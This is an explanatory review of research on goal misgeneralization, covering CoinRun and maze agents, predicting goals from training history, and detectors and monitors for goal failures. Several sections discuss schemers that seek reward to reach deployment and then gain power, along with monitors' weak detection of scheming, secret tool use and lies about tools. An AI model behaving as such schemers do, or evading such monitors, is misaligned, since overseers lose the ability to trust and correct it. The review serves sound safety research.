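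Economists have designed incentives that make people reveal what they know. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer hands over the object. A deployed model usually receives no reward for an honest answer, so its developers depend on whatever goal it acquired in training.

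Better tools for the evaluator should narrow the gap. A tool that exposes subtle flaws would let developers train on programs that an unaided engineer would misjudge. Those programs would distinguish reporting the truth from "report what the unaided engineer would think". They would not rule out "report what the engineer would think with the tool", which differs from the truth only on flaws the tool misses. Each improvement makes the remaining disagreement rarer, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

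### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Training may leave the goal open, so developers might try to learn about a finished model by watching it. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much an observer could predict this way under generous conditions. The observer has unlimited data on the AI system's circumstances, its decisions and their outcomes, but cannot look inside it. The system chooses the decision with the best expected outcome according to its world model, which is its account of what causes what. This world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

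In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, X and Y. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can be at one of two levels. The system has learned from patients who take no other medicine. It then receives patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one of those levels. The question is which treatment the system will choose for these new patients.

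The example has five hidden types of patient, all equally common. The table lists the treatments that work for each type, in training and with the second drug, under two possible world models.

| Patient type | At the drug's blood-pressure level without it? | Works in training | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | No | Y | Neither | X |
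| 3 | No | X | Y | X |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | Y | X |
| Success rate of X | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success rate of Y | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, so a system with either model would choose Y there. With the second drug, a system with the first model would still choose Y, but a system with the second model would switch to X. Observing the system in training, however long, could not show which model it has.

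Bellot and colleagues also calculated how far apart the possible models can be. The preference gap is the system's expected success rate for Y minus its expected success rate for X. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at the level it produces. Y works for both types and X for only one, which contributes 0.2 to the gap. The other three types make up 60 per cent of patients, and nobody has seen how they respond at the new level. The gap would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 if X worked for all of them and Y for none, and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 if the reverse were true.

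The paper expresses this as two lower bounds, −0.4 for the advantage of Y over X and −0.8 for the advantage of X over Y. The system may believe that X is better by up to 40 percentage points, or that Y is better by up to 80. A positive bound would have ruled out one of the treatments, but both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either. The observed behaviour still carries some information, since without any data both bounds would be −1.

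How much it reveals depends partly on how common the new value was in training. Suppose that a share *q* of the training patients were already at the drug's blood-pressure level, and that the treatments worked as they do for types 1 and 4. Y would then succeed for at least a share *q* of all patients, and X would succeed for at most half of that share plus everyone else, or 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*). If *q* is above two-thirds, Y's minimum is higher than X's maximum, and the observer can be sure that the system will choose Y. In the example, *q* is only 0.4, which is too low to guarantee this.

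Frequency therefore still matters in this account. The unknown part of the preference gap can be as large as 1 − *q* in either direction, and 1 − *q* is also the total variation distance between the distributions of patients' blood pressures in training and with the drug. Unfamiliar values make behaviour less predictable for an observer who assumes nothing about how the system's world model works.

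That observer is very cautious, however. The calculation would give the same range if the new value were the colour of the waiting room, because behaviour alone cannot exclude a world model in which the colour affects how patients respond. Most people would exclude that model anyway. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about what influences what can narrow the bounds, but those assumptions have to be added to the behavioural data. Observing the system in several environments can also narrow the bounds.

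The observer also needs to know what has changed. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and neither it nor the observer has any further information, both bounds return to −1 whatever the training data contained. Bellot and colleagues give an intermediate case, in which the system moves to an older population. It knows that 90 per cent of these patients have the relevant blood-pressure level, compared with 40 per cent in training, but does not know why. For patients at that level, the bounds are −0.55 and −1. Blood pressure has moved by less than it did with the second drug, where the share rose to 100 per cent, yet the observer can guarantee less about the system's choice. (The method used in this case does not always give the tightest possible bounds, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

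In all of these cases, the observer knows that the system's goal is to make patients better, but does not know the system's beliefs. If it chose X for patients on the second drug and they did badly, that could be a mistake about medicine, and so a capability failure. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned some proxy for the patient's health, which adds to the uncertainty. If nothing connects the proxy to real health, no prediction is possible. If at least 90 per cent of the good outcomes in training are also good according to the proxy, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82, somewhat worse than −0.4 and −0.8.

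The observer could also ask the system which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues exclude such answers as evidence because a system may not do what it says it will. Friedl and colleagues' result gives a specific reason for caution. Developers can reward correct answers about situations they can check, but this training doesn't determine whether the system, when asked about other situations, reports its own expectation or gives the answer its evaluators would find convincing.

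## The case for the learner's biases and training history

No developer can try a model in every possible situation, so training never rules out every rival goal. Even an agent that had mastered CoinRun with the coin in every possible place might have learned to get the coin until 2030 and avoid it afterwards. Yet many trained models keep their intended goal in situations that distinguish it from a rival, so the mere existence of a rival that fits the training isn't enough to make a model lose its intended goal. Friedl and colleagues proved that ambiguous training may produce an agent with the rival goal, but this could still be rare.

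On the fourth view, the outcome depends on which of the tied goals the learner settles on. Two learners could have the same training data and scores, yet only one might run past the coin when it moves. The difference would come from their inductive biases or what they had learned before. If so, someone who knew enough about a learner's biases and history should be able to predict which goal it will pursue.

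### A preference for simple goals

A first guess is that learners favour simple goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, applies this idea to CoinRun. A network should need fewer parameters to encode going to the end of the level than to encode picking up the coin and then going to the end. The parameters that a goal doesn't need can take any value, so more parameter settings produce the simpler goal, and training is more likely to reach one of them. A comment on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

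Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turned the guess into a theory of an idealised learner. After *n* episodes, this learner concentrates on the policies with the lowest value of

*nG* + λ log *n*

where *G* is a policy's average regret and λ measures its complexity. Roughly, λ is low if many nearby settings of the network do equally well.

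Suppose one policy is simpler than another, with a λ lower by 10, but has 0.05 more regret per episode. The learner favours the simpler policy until about 1,460 episodes, when the extra regret starts to outweigh the simplicity. If the extra regret is only 0.005, the switch happens at about 19,800 episodes. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "go right" and "get the coin" can both have zero regret. The regret term is then zero for both, so more levels of the same kind only strengthen the preference for whichever policy is simpler.

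In a small cheese maze, a real network went through stages like those in the theory. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and at a random spot in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the corner, collecting the cheese if it could on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose.

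Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how their idealised learner relates to the training methods used in practice. It is also hard to predict what will be simple for a given network. We can't tell from simplicity alone whether an agent rewarded for reaching red crosses will go for red things or crosses.

### Maze agents with one or two goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red or blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight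 red and black goals. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each test maze had two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added green as a new colour and the circle and hollow diamond as new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 episodes with each pair. These 108 agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so they had never had to choose between two.

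The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. To measure coherence, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the scores determine the agent's choices by the same formula that preference-based learning applies to people's choices. An agent that fits this rule cannot prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. That figure excludes near-ties and includes another 190 agents whose training included distractors, extra objects that gave no reward.

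The agents generally preferred shape to colour. Their preference was strongest for crosses and weakest for black, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In one of Koch and colleagues' mazes, the agent also followed colour over shape. The bias therefore depends on the particular colours and shapes, not just on whether a feature is a colour or a shape.

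Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects, although neither had appeared in the second stage of training.

The effect of training order depended on whether the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Presumably it could already collect much of the reward by going to red things, so there was little pressure to learn about crosses. Agents often valued crosses much less when the cross came second and shared its colour with the first goal. When the two goals had nothing in common, reversing the order made no strong difference. Goodman's idea of entrenchment similarly favours what has been used in the past.

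### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, equal to the total number of colours and shapes, and simulates how training changes those ten numbers.

1. The ten numbers start at a common value. A table called the saliency matrix converts them into a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
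2. The simulated agent chooses between reaching the goal object and reaching nothing, which has a value of 0. It reaches the goal with probability *P* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*). A distractor, if there is one, becomes a third option.
3. The simulation takes 100 small steps, each of which changes the ten numbers in the direction that most increases *P* plus a bonus for randomness. With no distractor, the bonus stops the goal's value from rising above 1/τ, where τ is the size of the bonus.
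4. If there is a second stage, the simulation repeats the process with the new goal, starting from the numbers that the first stage produced.
5. For each test pair, the final values give the probabilities that the agent will reach one object, the other or neither.

The saliency matrix, the starting value and τ together have 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young chose them to make the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

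A simplified calculation shows how the method reproduces the effects of training history. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to about 1.43. The fitted strengths, which determine how fast each feature gains value, were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The calculation assumes that all values start at zero, that each stage runs until the goal's value reaches 1.43, and that training on one feature does not directly affect another.

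| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red a value of 0.81. The red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 0.81, which leaves only 0.63 for red and the cross to share. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage contains no diamonds. This simulated agent would slightly prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although the cross was the more recent goal.

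The full method predicted the real agents well. The table compares it with simpler versions. The mismatch is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The last column again leaves out near-ties.

| Version | Mismatch | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
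| Ignores effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | – |

Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent, which takes 7,152 numbers, reduces the mismatch only to 0.092. The full method therefore closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between uniform guessing and the best result that any system of scores could achieve. It did almost as well on agents left out of the fitting, with a mismatch of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than uniform guessing did (0.185 against 0.378). It was less accurate at predicting which of the two objects an agent preferred, ignoring how often the agent reached neither, and got 79.0 per cent of these preferences right.

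The comparison clearly supports the historical view's claim that what an agent learned earlier matters, but gives less support to its claim that the order matters. Forgetting the first stage lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, while ignoring the order of the stages lowers it by less than one. Order effects can be large for particular pairs of goals, but either they account for little of the overall variation or the method captures them poorly.

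All of this comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not check whether repeating the same training would lead to the same preferences. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its features, which suits coloured shapes but might not suit a goal such as honesty. In their research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), they acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that training information alone can predict a language model's values in this way. (A later section takes up fine-tuning experiments that bear on the question.)

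### The behavioral selection model

The candidate goals of more capable systems are harder to list than colours and shapes. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to reason about them in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which describes an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it, as when reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind actions that led to high reward. In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome.

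Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. They identify three kinds of motivation that could all lead to the highest possible reward:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping their influence after training.
- Schemers want something that lies beyond training, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run. They seek reward because it helps them reach deployment with their goal intact.
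- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives and habits, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the reward model in another, which add up to high reward across the training tasks.

All three can behave the same way throughout training and very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to gain power, a fitness-seeker might keep doing whatever seems likely to earn reward, and a kludge might behave much as before or do something odd. Developers could tell some of them apart with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants only reward would accept, while one that wants to keep its influence would refuse because accepting would give its developers a reason to retrain it.

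The intended motivation may not be among those that earn the most reward in training. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, an agent that writes correct code earns less reward than one that also passes the faulty tests. In CoinRun, by contrast, pursuing the coin earned as much reward in training as pursuing any other goal.

Fitness can't distinguish between equally fit motivations, so the model also needs what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes one motivation more likely than another. These include what a language model learned from text before reinforcement learning, and preferences for motivations that are simple or take little computation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) applies this to schemers, which need extra machinery to keep track of why they seek reward and when to stop. If training never uses that machinery, it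 may degrade and leave a fitness-seeker. Kludges have a different weakness, because each new training task may require a new habit, whereas a general motivation already covers it. But a small set of habits may be enough if developers use only a few reward functions.

These arguments support different conclusions, and the model provides no way to weigh them against each other. It is more useful for finding the tied candidates than for choosing among them.

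Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that the model handles path dependence poorly. For example, an agent penalized for clumsy early attempts to cheat on a task may stop trying and never discover a subtler form of cheating that would have earned more reward. A model that compares motivations by their reward over a typical episode can't represent this history. Brown and Young's experiment is a small example of path dependence. They trained agents on red diamonds and then red crosses, and what the agents learned in the second stage depended on the values they already had.

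In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen named a more serious omission, which is that the model ignores how an AI system might change its own motivations by reflecting on them. Such reflection could turn out to be the main cause of those motivations. The model also omits many of the concrete ways motivations can arise. Mallen compared AI motivations to human motivation, much of which comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and expected them to keep changing in deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. If so, even a perfect account of training would not be enough to predict what a system will later pursue.

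### Counting the possible goals

One way to break a tie without knowing the learner's biases is to count the possible models on each side. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out such an argument for expecting schemers. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because paperclips, staples and happiness all give it a reason to perform well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

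Carlsmith does not fully accept this "strict" version, because training may favour one class over another regardless of how many members each has. Similarly, someone whose neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that a capable, goal-directed model would end up as a schemer if trained with the basic methods of the time on varied, long-running tasks.

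Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise at all. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The other 99,999,008 problems each have 19,999 possible answers, so an astronomical number of functions fit the examples perfectly, and nearly all of them get most of the other problems wrong. The network still learned to add, even though networks can represent bad functions like these. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks' parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

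According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability just because we know of no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord of a circle, meaning a straight line between two points on its edge, and want to know the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it, and neither does a "random" goal that fits the training data.

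In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting answered that we should count settings of the network. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. One commenter asked what the counting then adds. Nearly every guess about a coin's bias is wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6, because some guesses are far more probable than others.

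The reply succeeds against the strict argument. Once the possibilities are weighted, the conclusion depends on the weights, which come from the learner's actual biases. But Belrose and Pope also put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, which doesn't follow from the failure of an argument for it. (They also offer some brief reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming.) Their evidence about generalisation mostly concerns new examples of a familiar task. The CoinRun agent also generalised in that sense, because it could cross levels it had never seen, but it still ran past the coin. Good performance on new addition problems shows that networks have strong and often helpful biases, but it can't show which goal a network will learn when two goals fit every training example.

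### Where the biases matter

Underdetermination means that a model might have learned any of several goals, and the learner's biases and training history determine how likely each one is. They explain why a contrived rival such as "get the coin until 2030" is of little concern, and why two agents with the same final task can differ. Brown and Young trained some agents on red crosses alone and others on red diamonds followed by red crosses. Both groups finished training with the same goal object but made different choices afterwards.

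But a bias affects which goal an agent learns only when its training is consistent with more than one goal. An agent trained on red crosses could learn to pursue either red things or crosses, and the difference doesn't matter if it only ever meets red crosses. If it meets a blue cross and a red ring, the bias determines which one it goes to. A strong bias toward crosses would then lead it to the right object if its designers wanted crosses, but to the wrong one if they wanted red objects.

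Learning what the biases are also requires situations that distinguish one feature from another. Brown and Young could fit their 57 numbers only because they had tested hundreds of agents on objects that separated colour from shape, and already knew that those were the features to separate. If the agents had also responded to something nobody had thought to vary, such as an object's distance from the nearest wall, neither the scores nor the saliency matrix would have represented it.

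## Do detectors of unusual inputs catch goal failures?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. It might catch a change in a feature that designers didn't test because nobody thought to vary it. If models tend to lose their intended goal in unfamiliar situations, a detector could raise an alarm before the model acts on the wrong goal. CoinRun is a good place to check this because researchers know exactly which change causes the failure there.

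### A CoinRun agent that can ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the changed levels. At each time step, a rule determined whether it asked for help, and if it did, the expert chose its action for that step. The researchers set no penalty for asking, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared rules that led the agent to ask equally often.

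Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about what to do. At each step the network gives every action a score, called a logit, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The agent asked for help if

- the highest probability was below a threshold,
- the highest logit was below a threshold,
- the probability of the action it had picked was below a threshold,
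- the logit of that action was below a threshold, or
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions, was above a threshold.

All five rules beat the agent playing alone, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent usually asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. It may have become uncertain only when the level did not end as usual.

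The thresholds came from ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask in 20 per cent of ordinary steps. In the changed levels it also asked in very nearly 20 per cent of steps, and the two rates were just as close at other percentiles. This suggests that, by these measures, the agent was on average about as sure of its actions when heading for the wrong target as it had been in training.

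Trinh and colleagues then tried a standard anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD, which learns to map the training inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One version took the screen image as input, and the other took the agent's features, which are the activity in the second-to-last layer of its network. The feature version did clearly better than the uncertainty rules, but the image version did only slightly better, perhaps because the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters.

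Requesting the expert's help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed the five uncertainty rules and roughly matched both versions of the detector. The improvement over playing alone is therefore no evidence that any rule detected the moved coin. Random requests had the advantage of coming early in the level, when the expert could still steer the agent towards the coin. The feature detector also triggered requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the coin's appearance.

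### Whether the agent's features include the coin

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the changed levels. Each helper decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act. Both far outperformed every other rule, and even the expert playing alone. Designers could rarely train helpers this way in practice, because they would need the test situations in advance.

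The first helper received the image on the screen, and it called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's features, and it called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It tended to call near ledges, where the agent has to choose whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so calling the expert there was a good way to get the coins without locating them.

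The researchers concluded that the agent's features don't represent the coin. This fits Koch and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on their agent's estimates of future reward. The evidence is indirect, because the second helper might have ignored information about the coin if ledges worked well enough. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen.

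If the conclusion is right, any detector built on a model's own features can detect only what the model has learned to represent. An agent can earn full reward in ordinary CoinRun levels without representing the coin, so training may not produce the feature that distinguishes the two goals.

### A rule that works like a clock

Pavel Czempin and colleagues followed up this experiment in 2026, according to a summary by Plaut, who worked on both studies. In the new version, when the agent asks for help, the expert takes over for the rest of the level. Neither Deep-SVDD nor a detector based on disagreement between several models beat a baseline that asks with a fixed probability at the start of each level. Two simple rules did best. One asked when the highest action probability was below a threshold, and the other, called Heuristic, asked with a fixed probability at every step.

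Heuristic ignores what is on the screen, but it is still more likely to ask when the agent fails. If the agent asks with a probability of 0.002 at each step, the chance that it has asked is 18 per cent after 100 steps and 86 per cent after 1,000. An agent that happens to run into the coin finishes early and probably never asks, while one that keeps jumping against the wall probably does. The random rule in the first study chose when to ask in the same way, and it was hard to beat there too.

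The probability threshold did better than in the first study, possibly because the expert now keeps control after the agent asks for help. An agent that becomes uncertain at the wall asks after it has passed the coin, but the expert can then go back for it.

Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best, and notes that Heuristic works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He suggests testing a version in which the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, where asking for help at the wall would be too late.

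The difficulty also appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent or an expert should act, in 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and robot tasks. The agents had mastered their training tasks but had never worked with an expert before the test. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. The researchers attribute this shortfall to the simple kinds of policy that the methods consider. The paper's scores combine reward with a penalty for using the expert, so they don't separate goal failures from capability failures.

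### What detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a general reason to expect such results. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has some feature that separates the two. Training did not require it to learn what distinguishes airplanes from both.

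Many detectors use a network of this kind. Some measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the network is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different source. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and used a standard feature detector to look for dogs. Given one dog and one familiar picture, the detector would rate the dog as more unusual only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

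A network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A network can be uncertain about a photograph simply because it contains two familiar objects, and it can be confident about an unfamiliar image. In tests on 14 image networks, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, uncertainty-based detectors wrongly accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

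The usual remedies have limits. Choosing the most informative features improved one detector by over ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one collection of unfamiliar images made it worse at detecting others. As another remedy, Li and colleagues added an "anything else" category to a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then put bottles and cans in that category, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. A third remedy, training a network to be uncertain about outliers, lowered its accuracy by more than ten per cent on images that had changed in harmless ways.

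Even a perfect description of the training data is not enough to build the best detector. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a spread of 1. A detector based only on the exact first curve rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar number, it scores the unfamiliar one higher about 86 per cent of the time. A detector that rates larger numbers as more unusual raises this to 92 per cent, but choosing it requires knowing where the unfamiliar numbers lie.

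A detector of goal failures would have to recognise novelty and also separate novelty that matters to the goal from novelty that doesn't. Langosco and colleagues' example of a capability failure in CoinRun is an agent whose view has altered contrast. A good detector of unusual images should flag every frame of such a level, although the intended and unintended goals still require the same actions. Better novelty detection would not remove these false alarms, because the frames are unusual.

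### Detectors for language models

The best evidence in favour of detectors comes from language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied guard models, which read a conversation and estimate whether it is unsafe. The training data of existing guard models covers so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new one, so the researchers trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour.

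They then added two detectors. One used perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns a low probability to the words in a new conversation. The other measured how far the guard model's internal activity was from its usual range on safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught, at thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations.

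| Kind of conversation | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of a kind included in training | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Secretly using tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The average over all eight rows improves from 38.8 to 45.7 per cent, and the average over the seven new kinds improves from 31.3 to 39.2 per cent. In another family of models, a small guard model with a detector matched or beat a guard model 20 times its size that had no detector.

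Most of the gains come where the misbehaviour changes much of the text. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few unusual words in an otherwise ordinary exchange hardly affect it. Feng and colleagues say this is why it misses lies about tools. Image detectors have the same problem with the small coin in CoinRun.

Three of the four new kinds with large gains (scheming, sycophancy and control) also paired ordinary prompts with strange responses. The detectors could therefore react to the misbehaviour itself. In CoinRun, this would be like noticing that the character has run past the coin, which is useful but comes later than noticing that the coin has moved.

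When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the monitor with both detectors flagged 97.8 per cent of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Most of these false alarms came from the detector based on internal activity. With the guard model but without the other detector, it flagged 98.4 per cent. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to its reference data cut this to 7.6 per cent and left the average catch rate at 44.8 per cent. False alarms may therefore be easy to remove once people have checked that a new kind of input is harmless, but for an input where two goals differ, that check requires knowing what the right behaviour would be.

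### The same shift, different models

Distance also has a limitation that even a better detector could not remove. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. The models may differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other random parts of training.

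The researchers compared such models on stress tests, each of which checks a specific requirement, for example by measuring accuracy separately for different groups or using images from a different instrument. Models that looked interchangeable in the ordinary evaluation behaved differently under these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

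D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the best model for the training data has to rely on something misleading. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the marks were informative in the training images, any model that made full use of those images would rely on them. Two models trained in the same way should therefore share this fault, whereas with underspecification they can differ.

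All the models in such a comparison undergo the same shift, so the statistical distance between the two sets of data can't explain why one model fails and another doesn't. A bound based on that distance may hold for all of them, but it can't distinguish them either. The models can differ because the training data fit more than one goal (underdetermination), and the learner's biases, together with chance, explain which goal each model learns.

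This suggests training several copies and checking whether they disagree. But agreement is weak evidence that the training data fit only one goal, because a strong bias can make every copy learn the same goal even when others fit equally well. Koch and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues each trained CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

### Accuracy as a predictor

Models may also behave more predictably under shift than these results suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of a standard image collection,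 and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Models with different designs, settings, lengths of training and amounts of data mostly followed the same line.

The researchers used the probit scale to get straight lines. This scale converts an accuracy into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data has about 87.5 per cent on shifted data, and one with 99 per cent has about 94.8 per cent.

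These results are also hard to explain with the distance view. A distance bound predicts shifted accuracy precisely only when shifted and original accuracy are almost equal. Here they differed substantially, yet original accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well.

Miller and colleagues report exceptions to their own finding. Among models trained to find tumours in tissue images, those with 95 per cent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent on images from a new hospital. Large variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. When they added Gaussian noise to photographs, the R² between accuracy on the original and noisy photographs was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. For wildlife photographs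 from new cameras, R² was 0.88 for networks pretrained on other images and 0.54 for networks without pretraining.

Their theory gives conditions under which to expect the line. They model two classes of input as bell-shaped clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift changes the distance between the clouds and their spread, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whichever direction a given model relies on, so the move affects all the models about equally. The slope of the line then depends only on how the distance and the spread have changed. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can disappear completely.

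Moving the coin resembles the second case. The change is tiny, but it affects exactly the feature that separates "get the coin" from "go right". Even a shift that isn't malicious can do this, as long as it affects something on which the rival rules differ.

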